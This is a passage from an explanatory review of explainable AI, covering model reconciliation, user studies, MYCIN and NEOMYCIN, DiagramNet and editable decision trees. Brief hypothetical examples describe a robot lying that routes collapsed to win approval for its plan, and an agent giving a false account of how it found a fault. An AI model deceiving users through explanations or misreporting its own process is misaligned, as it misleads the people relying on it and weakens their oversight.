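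In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a map that might be out of date and a route proposed by the robot, and had to decide whether the route was the best one or merely possible. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation cost 5. On six of the 12 maps, the robot sometimes proposed the route that the player would expect, or a compromise, instead of its own best route. The averages resembled the figures in the route example:

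| Robot's plan | Corrections needed | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the player would expect | 0 | 16 |

Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. They usually did so even when a plan patch showed only that the route was possible, so they seem to have noticed what the patch did not show. Most participants said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

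People asked for explanations less often when the robot proposed the route they would expect, but they still asked about a third of the time. The paper attributes this to caution and to the effort of checking a route, but the rules of the game may be enough to explain it. Players knew their map might be wrong, so a route that looked best on it might not be the best. If an explanation would resolve the doubt, the scoring made it worth asking whenever a player was less than about 93% sure. Players had also heard that accepting an impossible route would lose them 400 points, although the game contained no such routes.

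Both samples were small and consisted of students at one university, nearly all of them men in the second study. The main result of the second study covers only people who chose to see an explanation, so it can't show how much the explanation improved their performance. Neither study tested whether the players understood the robot better afterwards. They had corrected a map of one building, which is much simpler than a lasting model of how a robot behaves.

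### When the system doesn't know the user's model

In both studies, the researchers supplied the outdated map, so they knew which differences needed correcting. A real system rarely knows what its user believes. This is the main objection to model reconciliation, and Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged it in 2017 but set it aside. In some settings, the system has no way to find out what the user believes. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) considers reports for a worker who is about to take over a task. The report has to be written before anyone can question the worker, whose identity may not be known yet. The paper therefore aims for an accurate record of the task rather than a model of the reader.

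If the system can narrow down the user's possible models, it can look for an explanation that works for all of them. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 method of this kind. For example, if the robot doesn't know whether the commander has heard about the rubble on A, it can mention both A and B. At worst, it tells her something she already knows. But the method fails if her actual model isn't among the ones the robot considered.

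The system can also discover the differences through dialogue. In the method of Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, the robot states its plan and the user says what seems wrong with it. Applied to the route example, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The robot proposes B, and the commander objects that B is blocked.
2. The robot tells her that B is open. She replies that A is still faster.
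3. The robot tells her about the rubble on A, and she agrees.

The robot learns from each objection which correction she needs next. They never discuss the storeroom, so her map and the robot's still differ after she agrees. The difference does no harm until a later task takes the robot past the storeroom.

Dung and Son tested the method on 72 planning problems, and it reached agreement in one to seven rounds. The "user" was another program, which could check any plan perfectly and name the exact condition that failed. People are less precise, and a commander might say only that the route "seems odd". The method also assumes that both sides are truthful, use the same vocabulary and never misunderstand each other.

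*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue in which the system needs no model of the user in advance. The dialogue ends when the user has no more questions or objections, whether or not they agree with the system. In an experiment, 97 people tried to find out why a fictional cleaning robot had no internet connection. Half received a single explanation based on what the researchers assumed they knew. The others could choose up to four follow-up questions. On a four-question test, the dialogue group averaged 2.60 correct answers and the single-explanation group averaged 0.30.

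Each test question had four options, so random guessing would have averaged 1, and the group that averaged 0.30 scored below chance. These people had probably seen an explanation that left out what the test covered, and then picked plausible wrong answers. The dialogue group could obtain more information, so the experiment can't show how much of its large advantage came from talking and how much from knowing more. Within that group, people who asked only one question averaged 1.18, and those who asked more averaged 3.02.

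### Guessing the difference from a question

A user's question often reveals what they believe. Someone who asks "Why can't you pick up the greenish cup?" assumes that the robot knows what a cup is, can see this one and can lift it. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to work out which of these assumptions is wrong. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments.

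The language model picks out the action and the object in the question and compares them with the robot's records in four steps:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object? If not, that is the explanation.
2. Can it already perform the action? If so, it tells the user that nothing prevents it.
3. Has it detected the object in the room? If not, it says so.
4. Is some condition blocking the action? If so, it names the condition. Otherwise it says that it hasn't learned the action.

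The language model matches the greenish cup to "green_mug", which is in the robot's list of known objects but not among those it has detected. The robot therefore replies that it can't find the cup. It needs to identify only the user's belief that conflicts with its records, not build a full model of the user.

The experimenters first tried the system on the real robot in two sequences of everyday tasks. Then they tested it on a digital copy of the robot with 40 recorded situations, each run three times.

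| What the system had to do | Situations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether the robot had detected an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition blocked an action | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to find an object it had missed | 16 | 78.1% |

Some of the errors came from the names in the robot's records. The records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on blocked actions to 92.4%. The same model did considerably worse with only a camera image and no access to the records, so its explanations were not just ones that anyone could have guessed.

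One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. The answers described the robot's records accurately. No users took part, so the test can't show whether the system correctly guesses what people believe, or whether they understand the robot better after the system's reply. Besch and colleagues propose a user study as the next step.

### When users infer too much

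Even when a system chooses the right correction, the user may not apply it as intended. A minimal explanation is meant to change the commander's mind about only A and B. But she might conclude that her whole map is unreliable and start to doubt C as well.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, found that people often revise more than they have to. In one experiment, 60 people read statements about everyday matters, a new fact that contradicted them, and an explanation of the contradiction. They chose which statements to keep, change or discard. When changing one statement would have been enough, they changed between two and three on average. Some extra changes may have been sensible, since the explanations described exceptions that could apply to several statements. The experiment didn't involve AI or plans, but it suggests that a designer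 shouldn't count on users to make exactly the changes that an algorithm has calculated.

Users can also misinterpret explanations. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw bars showing how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. One participant noticed that three factors had lowered the score and concluded that all three were too low. The bars don't support this, because a factor can also lower the score by being too high. Another display used curves to show how the score would change if a single factor changed. All nine participants used the curves to judge which factors had mattered most to the current score, which the curves can't show.

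Further explanations didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Some people took whatever seemed to agree with their first interpretation as confirmation and ignored the rest.

Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed for this problem. When a user asks a question, it checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If not, it tells the user why, then shows an explanation that can. Unlike correcting the commander's map, this corrects a mistake about the explanation rather than the system.

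Xuan and colleagues tested it online with 316 people. One group saw only the bars or the curves. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and a third used the full Explanation Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people answered correctly.

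| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that states limits | Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Users of Explanation Navigator also did better than the first group on the questions that the explanation could answer (80.4% against 67.6% for the bars), so they had learned when to answer "cannot tell", not just to say it more often. Extra time doesn't explain its advantage over the simpler chatbot, because both groups took about 16 minutes. The first group took only ten minutes and couldn't ask questions, so less practice may explain some of its disadvantage. Everyone took the test straight after the training, and it covered two types of explanation and one credit-scoring task, so it is still unknown whether people remember the lesson a month later or apply it to other explanations.

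### When the user is right

Model reconciliation normally treats the system's model as correct, so an explanation can replace a person's true belief with a false one. Suppose that after the robot last scanned route B, the ceiling fell in, and a firefighter told the commander by radio. To correct her model, the robot tells her that B is open. If she believes it, the explanation is complete by the formal definition, because B looks best in her new model. The definition doesn't require either model to match the building.

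*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) defends the assumption that the robot's model is correct by arguing that a robot that knew its model was wrong would already have changed it. It adds that an explanation may instead lead to "an error report" from the user. This is an advantage of stating corrections openly. If the robot tells the commander "B is open", she can reply that it isn't, whereas if it just sets off, she may not find out about its mistake in time.

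The robot then has to decide what to do with her reply. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that assumes neither side is correct. When the person objects or does something unexpected, a language model decides which side lacks information and what to add. If the person lacks it, the robot asks them to repeat the new fact in their own words. The paper reports no results, but it describes a planned experiment in which each side would hold true but incomplete facts, so pooling them can only help. The collapsed ceiling is a harder case, because the two sides contradict each other and one must be wrong.

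Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot lets the user overrule it. If it won't use the microwave because its model lists the door as closed, the user can say "But the microwave is open!" and the robot updates the model. This helps when the camera has made a mistake, but it also lets a mistaken user add a false fact to the model. Where checking is easy, it is safer for the robot to treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, for example by pointing its camera at the microwave.

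Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the model of a user's beliefs that helps a system explain itself can also help it deceive. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that if explanations didn't have to agree with the planner's own model, it could give false ones that made its plan look best. For example, the robot could win approval for B by falsely telling the commander that A and C have collapsed and that B is the only way in.

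Even an honest explanation can make a plan look sensible without making it acceptable. The models in this research include the system's goals as well as its actions and their costs, so an explanation can correct the user's beliefs about what the system is trying to achieve. If the coding agent told the programmer that its only goal is to finish the repair quickly, and that it does not aim to keep her passwords private, she would understand why it opened the file and would also have a good reason to stop it.

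## Building systems that reason the way their users do

Telling the programmer that the coding agent can open ignored files would correct her mental model. The agent's maker could instead make the agent skip those files, as she expects. Like explicable planning, this would change what the agent does but not necessarily how it decides.

Cognitive alignment means designing a system to reach its conclusions by steps like those its users would take. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that the system must give faithful explanations, which report the process that actually produced the output. Their standard is how users would reason with enough time and information, so the system doesn't have to copy how they reason when rushed or tired.

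### Correct rules that explained nothing

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. It used about 400 rules that its developers had worked out with physicians, and it did well in formal evaluations. If a doctor asked why it had requested a piece of information, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply.

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule, against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, puzzled him from the start. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what the words meant but not why the rule was correct. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN's rules left out this reason, so displaying the rule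 only repeated the instruction.

A doctor who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that a drug that discolours a child's teeth may still be worth using if the infection might kill the child.

Other rules mixed several kinds of knowledge. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, take apart one that names a bacterium, Diplococcus, as a possible cause of meningitis if five conditions hold:

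| Condition in the rule | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis, and the meningitis is bacterial | The order makes the program work from general diseases to specific ones |
| Only circumstantial evidence is available | A companion rule covers patients with laboratory evidence and gives alcoholism less weight |
| The patient is at least 17 | This stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
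| The patient is an alcoholic | This is the real evidence, because alcoholics may breathe in bacteria from their own mouths |

MYCIN checked all five conditions in the same way. Its rules did not mark the last condition as the evidence and the others as preliminary checks, or even record that Diplococcus is a bacterium.

This caused trouble when GUIDON had to judge a student's reasoning. In one session, a student suggested that the bacterium Neisseria was causing the infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this. Yet MYCIN had a rule linking Neisseria with ages 15 to 55. The program hadn't applied the rule because it had not yet established that the patient had bacterial meningitis. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) considers it reasonable to jump from a few facts to a likely cause,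 as the student did.

MYCIN's questions also jumped around. In one consultation it asked in turn about brain surgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, hospital infection and throat disease. It tried its rules in the order the developers had entered them, so the true answer to "Why ask about housing before alcohol?" was that the housing rule had a lower number. A student could not have learned anything about diagnosis from that answer.

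### Rebuilding MYCIN around a physician's strategy

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. He illustrated them with the rule that, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, the cause may be E. coli or one of two similar bacteria.

- Support is the reason the rule is true. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.
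- Structure is the set of categories that connects the rule to others. Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, and E. coli is one of the unusual causes of meningitis.
- Strategy is the plan that brings the rule to mind. The physician looks for anything that would widen the range of possible causes.

In NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. They based the strategy on records of how experts solved cases and wrote it as general rules that name no disease. For example, if two diseases under consideration differ in how they develop, such as in how far they spread, one rule directs the program to ask a question that will tell them apart.

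NEOMYCIN could also start with a specific hypothesis, as the student had. Given a stiff neck and a headache, it considered meningitis at once, before establishing that there was any infection. MYCIN did not need to do this because it relied on the doctor to suspect meningitis. NEOMYCIN took over that task, so its developers also had to add other causes of headache and fever, such as tumours and poisoning.

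Its questions also followed a physician's habits. In a sample case, to determine whether the patient had leukaemia, it first asked whether anything had weakened the patient's defences. A "no" would have ruled out leukaemia and several other conditions at once.

In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN's results were comparable to MYCIN's, and it asked fewer questions. Adopting a physician's strategy therefore seemed to reduce performance little, if at all. Clancey and Letsinger didn't test whether students understood NEOMYCIN better, and their sample case used a cut-down version with only one or two rules for most diseases.

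The project also raised the question of whose reasoning to copy. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. For example, they had no need to think about growing bones each time they treated a child. A program that copied only the experts' thinking would leave out what a student needs to hear, so NEOMYCIN kept the intermediate steps that justify a rule as text for its explanations. The program didn't go through these steps to reach its diagnosis.

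An explanation does not have to be true to be helpful. Teachers long told medical students to imagine bacteria eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that account, but Clancey notes that it still works as a memory aid.

Only some users need a program that reasons like a physician. Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that a rule-based system for consultation "need not be a psychological model". A doctor who wants advice on one prescription can tolerate questions in an odd order, but a student who will later have to diagnose patients alone needs to learn a good order.

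Looking back in 1993, Clancey still thought strategy, structure and support were useful distinctions, but he had changed his mind about support. He had earlier treated the justification of a rule as objective proof that it was correct. He now thought people could argue for or against any rule as circumstances changed, so it was more useful to record why the developers had chosen it and what had been wrong with the previous version. He also regretted treating experts as the source of all knowledge and users as people who lacked it. If he could start again, he would give students MYCIN and challenge them to find patients it got wrong.

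### Diagnosing a heart murmur

Unlike MYCIN, whose developers wrote its rules by hand, a neural network learns from examples and has no readable rules to rearrange. In *Diagrammatization*, Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) built a physician's way of reasoning into such a network, DiagramNet, which diagnoses heart valve diseases from sound.

A healthy heartbeat makes two sounds, "lub" and "dub". A faulty valve adds a murmur, and medical students learn to recognise each disease by how the murmur's loudness changes:

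| Diagnosis | Shape of the murmur | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | – |
| Aortic stenosis | Grows louder, then softer | As the heart pumps |
| Mitral regurgitation | Stays level | As the heart pumps |
| Mitral valve prolapse | A click, often followed by a level murmur | As the heart pumps |
| Mitral stenosis | A click, a level rumble, then a rise | As the heart fills |

DiagramNet works in seven stages:

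1. It takes one second of sound and calculates how loud it is at each moment.
2. It marks where the murmur starts and ends.
3. It makes a quick first diagnosis, using what it learned from locating murmurs.
4. It proposes every possible diagnosis and retrieves the murmur shape that each would produce.
5. It adjusts the slopes and timing of each shape to fit the recording as closely as possible.
6. It measures how badly each shape still fits and uses the results, together with the phase of the heartbeat, to make a second diagnosis.
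7. It combines the two diagnoses into a final one.

The misfit in the sixth stage is the average squared gap between the shape, h, and the actual loudness, a, over the n moments of the murmur:

d = [(h₁ − a₁)² + … + (hₙ − aₙ)²] / n

If a murmur's loudness at five moments is 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1, the best level line is at 2.6, with a misfit of 2.24. A shape that rises and falls can match all five values exactly, so its misfit is 0. This better fit points to aortic stenosis rather than mitral regurgitation.

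Choosing the shape that fits best isn't always enough, because more complicated shapes can also match simpler ones. A rise-and-fall shape becomes a level line when its slopes are zero, and the shape for mitral stenosis is flexible enough to fit a murmur from a prolapse. A physician would tell these two diseases apart by listening for whether the murmur came while the heart was pumping or filling.

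DiagramNet infers the heart's phase from a diagnosis, which is the reverse of how a physician reasons. If its quick first diagnosis is mitral stenosis, it records that the heart was filling; otherwise, it records that the heart was pumping. An explanation such as "This can't be mitral stenosis, because the heart was pumping" would therefore sound like a physician's reasoning but would misreport the system's.

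Lim and colleagues cut 1,000 recordings, 200 for each diagnosis, into 14,672 overlapping clips. They trained DiagramNet on half the clips and tested it on the rest, keeping all clips from the same recording in the same half. DiagramNet diagnosed 96.8% correctly, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary neural network.

They also tried giving an ordinary network a spectrogram, a picture of the pitches in the sound over time, but this helped very little. Networks that had to output the murmur's timing or shape as a set of numbers became worse at diagnosis. Networks that marked or redrew the murmur did better than the ordinary network but not as well as DiagramNet.

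It is less clear how much of the improvement came from reasoning like a physician. DiagramNet's quick first diagnosis was already more accurate than any of the alternatives, and its diagnosis based on shapes was less accurate. The researchers had also marked the murmurs by hand, and the ordinary network learned without those marks. Learning where the murmurs were may therefore have mattered more than comparing hypotheses.

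### Changing the reasoning or only the display

Seven medical students in their fourth or fifth year then tried the system on a total of 40 cases. For each case, they made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then saw an explanation. The explanation was either DiagramNet's murmur shape, drawn over the recording, or one of two heat maps from a network that used spectrograms. One heat map highlighted the moments that had most influenced the diagnosis, and the other highlighted pitches as well.

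| Explanation | Cases | Cases in which the student trusted the AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Murmur shape | 14 | 12 |
| Heat map of moments | 13 | 8 |
| Heat map of moments and pitches | 13 | 5 |

Six of the seven students found the murmur shape the most convincing. One said it could be understood "without having to think". That student had seen a murmur as level and noticed its rise and fall only after the AI drew the outline.

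In that case the outline was right. The researchers had included only cases that the AI diagnosed correctly, so trusting it was never a mistake. A familiar outline might also lead students to see a rise and fall that isn't there, and testing this would require cases in which the AI was wrong.

The students also compared systems that differed in two ways at once, since DiagramNet had both a different way of reasoning and a different display:

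| | Heat map | Murmur shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Tested with students | Not tested |
| Network that compares murmur shapes | Not tested | Tested with students |

A system in the top right cell would be easy to build. An ordinary network could choose a diagnosis, and a separate program could then draw the matching shape over the recording. Students would see much the same picture as they would from DiagramNet and might trust it just as much. They couldn't tell from the screen alone that the shape had played no part in the diagnosis. Lim and colleagues stress that DiagramNet fits its shapes before it settles on a diagnosis, and they point out that a picture added afterwards can't make a system more accurate.

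A researcher can test whether the shapes are part of DiagramNet's reasoning by scrambling the misfit scores. If they are, the final diagnosis would often change. If it almost always stayed the same, the diagnosis would come mainly from the quick first guess, and the shape would be mostly illustration.

Even a faithful murmur diagram covers only part of how a physician thinks. One student said that with a real patient she would also consider where on the chest the murmur was loudest, which DiagramNet has no information about.

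### Finding out how people reason

Lim and colleagues could use the murmur shapes taught in medical training. Moral judgements, such as which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, have no comparable standard, so designers have to find out how people make them.

A common method is to show people many pairs of options, record which they choose, and fit a formula to the choices. The formula is often linear, meaning it multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results. Keswani and colleagues object that these researchers don't check whether people think that way. They cite interviews on kidney allocation, published in 2025, in which many people described rules with thresholds that a linear model can't represent.

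A hypothetical example shows why. An interviewee says, "A transplant should give the patient at least five more years. If both patients would get that, choose whoever has waited longer." She faces two choices:

| | Patient A | Patient B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Gains 20 years, has waited 1 | Gains 6 years, has waited 2 | B |
| Second pair | Gains 4 years, has waited 10 | Gains 6 years, has waited 1 | B |

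A linear model gives each patient a score of g × years gained + w × years waited. Matching her first choice requires 6g + 2w > 20g + w, so w must be more than 14 times g. Matching her second requires 6g + w > 4g + 10w, so g must be more than 4.5 times w. Waiting longer counts in a patient's favour, so w is positive, and no pair of weights can then meet both conditions.

The designer could fix this by adding a factor for whether the patient gains at least five years. But they would first have to know about the threshold, and a list of choices doesn't show it directly. A neural network could learn to predict the choices without anyone discovering the rule, and then nobody could check whether it reasoned as she did.

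An interview can reveal the threshold a person uses, but people sometimes describe a neater rule than they follow. Designers should therefore check the rule against the same person's choices, as cognitive modellers do. Averaging thresholds across people can also produce a system that reasons like none of them, for example by using five years when one person uses three and another uses seven.

### Rules that users can edit

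Users can also write the rules themselves. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) first asked 14 students to do this with a simple editor. The students built decision trees of yes/no questions to predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each student also received a ready-made "guideline" tree and could see how accurate their own tree was.

The guideline trees were more accurate, but most students preferred trees that reflected their own thinking. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Another rejected the guidelines, saying they didn't really make sense. The students did want help with numbers, such as what counts as a normal resting blood pressure, and with finding the weak parts of their trees. Several rounds of editing often did little to improve the trees.

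CoExplain, the system that came out of this study, turns a user's tree into a neural network, improves it with data, and turns the result back into a tree. Take a tree that calls a house expensive if it has at least 200 square metres of living space, or if it is smaller but has a quality grade of at least 8. CoExplain gives each question two artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". It then combines their values, p and q, with simple arithmetic:

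- p and q: max(0, p + q − 1)
- p or q: min(1, p + q)

For a small, high-grade house, "not large" and "high grade" both have the value 1, so "and" gives max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and the network outputs "expensive". If the grade is low, "and" gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 and the network outputs "not expensive".

However, the neurons' values change smoothly between 0 and 1, so a house of exactly 200 square metres counts as half "yes" and half "no". This lets training move the thresholds gradually, but it also means the network may not match the user's tree exactly for cases near a threshold.

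The user can ask CoExplain to adjust only the thresholds or to reorganise the whole tree. When it reorganises, training tries to minimise three penalties together:

L = L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_topology

The first penalty is for wrong answers, the second for answers that differ from those of the user's tree, and the third for changes to the tree's structure. The user sets the weights λ_b and λ_t with sliders, and so decides how far the system may depart from their reasoning to become more accurate.

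CoExplain shows the result by training a new tree to imitate the network. In the later study, these trees gave the same answers as their networks in about 97% of cases, so the explanations were nearly but not perfectly faithful. The method has so far worked with small trees, at most four questions deep, and networks of about 150 neurons. A language model is far too large for anyone to edit in this way.

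### Testing the editable rules

Chen and colleagues compared three versions with 43 university students. Fifteen could only read the AI's tree, 14 could write and edit a tree without help, and 14 used CoExplain. To make the original AI disagree with the guidelines, the researchers trained it on one set of data and took the guideline trees from another. Everyone studied the guidelines, so those who could only read the tree then used an AI that followed different rules from the ones they had learned. The other two groups could make the AI follow rules similar to the guidelines.

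The researchers measured understanding by forward simulation. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 cases on each subject, first with the tree hidden and then with it visible. Accuracy is how often the AI itself was right.

| | Read only | Edit without help | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, incomes (tree hidden / visible) | 66.6% / 77.1% | 80.6% / 87.5% | 81.4% / 91.9% |
| Understanding, house prices | 61.6% / 61.9% | 82.5% / 89.6% | 80.6% / 87.6% |
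| Understanding, heart disease | 60.5% / 74.4% | 89.2% / 92.8% | 84.4% / 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits needed to turn the AI's tree into the guideline tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Time spent editing | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Both editing groups predicted the AI much better than the readers did, even with the tree hidden, and did not differ significantly from each other. CoExplain also saved time. People who edited without help lost accuracy on the original data, and CoExplain recovered about half of that loss.

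Editing may be an efficient way to tell a system how to reason. In a simulation with the heart data, an ordinary network needed 148 labelled examples to match the guideline as well as CoExplain did. Chen and colleagues estimate that a person would take 16 minutes to label that many.

### Writing a rule is also a way to learn it

Chen and colleagues attribute the better understanding to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. Participants' comments support this explanation. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

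But this explanation makes the study weaker evidence for cognitive alignment. The people who wrote rules also got an AI that largely followed the guideline they had studied, while the people who only read had an AI that didn't. The better scores could come from writing the rules, from the AI's match with the guideline, or from both.

| | AI largely follows the guideline | AI follows a different rule |
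|---|---|---|
| The user reads the AI's rule | No group | Read-only group |
| The user writes the AI's rule | Both editing groups | No group |

Two more groups would separate the causes. One would read the tree of an AI that already followed the guideline. If these people predicted the AI as well as the editors did, the match between its reasoning and the guideline would be enough. The other group would enter the unfamiliar AI's rule into the editing tool themselves, question by question. If they predicted the AI as well as the editors did, writing out the rule would be enough, and a system could reason in a completely unfamiliar way as long as its users wrote out its rules.

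Comparing the two editing groups doesn't settle the matter. People who edited without help made more changes, 14 on average against nine, and ended up with trees closer to the guideline. Either difference could have improved their understanding of the AI, yet they didn't understand it significantly better. Perhaps a little of either is enough, or perhaps 14 people per group were too few to detect a difference.

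The test was also easier for people who had written the rules, because they only had to remember their own tree to predict the AI. The readers had to set aside the guideline they had just studied and learn another one.

### When the user's reasoning is worse

The students' preference for their own rules is a different kind of problem, because a system can match its user perfectly and still give bad answers. On the original data, the AI was right 79% of the time when nobody could edit it and 60% when people edited it without help. Their edits did improve it on the guideline data, so whether editing helps depends on which data the next case resembles. The researchers knew this in the experiment, but a doctor who rewrites a diagnostic system may not know whether her patients differ from those in its training data or whether she is mistaken.

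A doctor may lose the benefit of a second opinion if an AI reasons the way she does. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 4% of cases. If the AI copies her reasoning exactly, both will be wrong in 20%. She will be able to predict everything it says, and its explanations will seem sensible to her even when they are wrong, because she would have given them herself.

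Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users can build their own errors into the system, and they see CoExplain's suggestions as a partial safeguard. Participants accepted about 90% of the suggested changes, so people who reject a more accurate rule from someone else may still accept improvements to their own. But people can accept a change without understanding it. One participant decided to "just follow the AI and see" when CoExplain kept dropping the age of a house from their tree.

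## Does familiar reasoning make a conclusion easier to understand?

The students who wrote their AI's rules could predict its answers well. Writing the rules may have helped them, or using an AI that reasoned in a familiar way may have. The case for cognitive alignment depends on familiarity helping. Keswani and colleagues expect people to follow an AI's reasoning more easily when it resembles their own, but they acknowledge that this hypothesis "has not been tested directly".

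They support it indirectly, with research on how people understand each other and what they think of AI systems. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People follow someone else's reasoning by comparing it with their own.
2. Familiar steps therefore take less effort to follow.
3. Less effort leads to real understanding, not just a feeling of it.
4. The steps people see are the ones that produced the conclusion.

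Suppose the coding agent reports that it found a fault the way the programmer would have, by checking what had changed since the login page last worked. She may understand this account immediately and still be unable to predict how the agent will handle the next fault. If the agent actually tried changes at random until the tests passed, she has understood a false account of what it did.

### Comparing the AI with oneself

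*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people expect an AI to judge as they would, and interpret its explanations by comparing them with the ones they would give. The researchers asked 41 people to predict which of two labels an image classifier had given each of 89 pictures. The classifier had mislabelled 59 of the pictures, but participants predicted the correct label 73% of the time.

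Another 46 people also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier. The heat maps raised the share of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier had made a mistake, but lowered it slightly when the classifier had been right.

Other participants marked the areas that they thought mattered for each label. Yang and colleagues then modelled how someone would interpret a heat map, e:

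P(c | e) ∝ P(c) × exp(−λ(1 − s))

P(c) is how likely the person thought label c was before seeing the map, s is how closely the map resembles the areas people marked for that label, and λ sets how much the resemblance counts. Suppose someone gives "toaster" an 80% chance and "quill" 20%. The map's resemblance to the marked areas, s, is 0.2 for "toaster" and 0.7 for "quill". If λ is 5, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by e^(5 × 0.5), or about 12, which raises the probability of "quill" from 20% to 75%.

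The model's accuracy scores correlated with people's at .86 across the pictures, and it predicted their answers better than a version that ignored the heat maps. This is good evidence that people interpret an AI's reasons by comparing them with human ones. However, the researchers averaged the marked areas, so they tested whether participants compare the AI's reasons with a typical person's, not with their own. People may also have expected correct labels because they think computers are good at easy pictures.

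The heat maps helped most when the classifier was wrong, probably because it had relied on odd parts of the picture. A strange explanation can therefore help people realize that the AI may not answer as they would.

### The cost of another point of view

Keswani and colleagues cite *Two independent sources of difficulty in perspective-taking/theory of mind tasks* (Samuel, Cole and Eacott, 2020) for the claim that unfamiliar reasoning takes more effort. In that experiment, 43 young adults looked at two digits in a grid, which a cartoon figure on the far side saw upside down. When asked to find the digit that the figure would see as a four, participants took 387 milliseconds longer if the other digit looked like a four from their own side. Their accuracy also fell from 97% to 89%.

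Keswani and colleagues infer that people have to suppress their own perspective to evaluate an unfamiliar one. However, participants' results on a standard test of ignoring distracting information did not predict the size of the delay. The experiment shows that a conflict between two views of a grid slows people down, but following an unfamiliar diagnosis is a very different task.

Evidence from medicine addresses the question more directly. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed the same images of skin lesions twice, first with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and then with its reasons as well. The AI gave its reasons in terms that dermatologists use. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

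| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 fixations | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and reasons | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Doctors looked more when they disagreed with the AI, although difficult images could cause both. The familiar reasons did not reduce how much they looked, perhaps because showing these reasons put more on the screen. Extra effort is not always bad, since a doctor who disagrees with an AI ought to look again.

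### Understanding and the feeling of it

People can find an explanation clear and still not know what the system will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how clear people found explanations with how well they could predict a simulated AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. A small peak or valley determined each line's class, but the rest of the line contained similar bumps. A heat map highlighted the part that mattered without revealing the answer.

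The researchers gave each of 200 people one of four versions. The best version highlighted exactly the right part of the line, and the other three shifted the highlighting sideways. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, where guessing would score 50%. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
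|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

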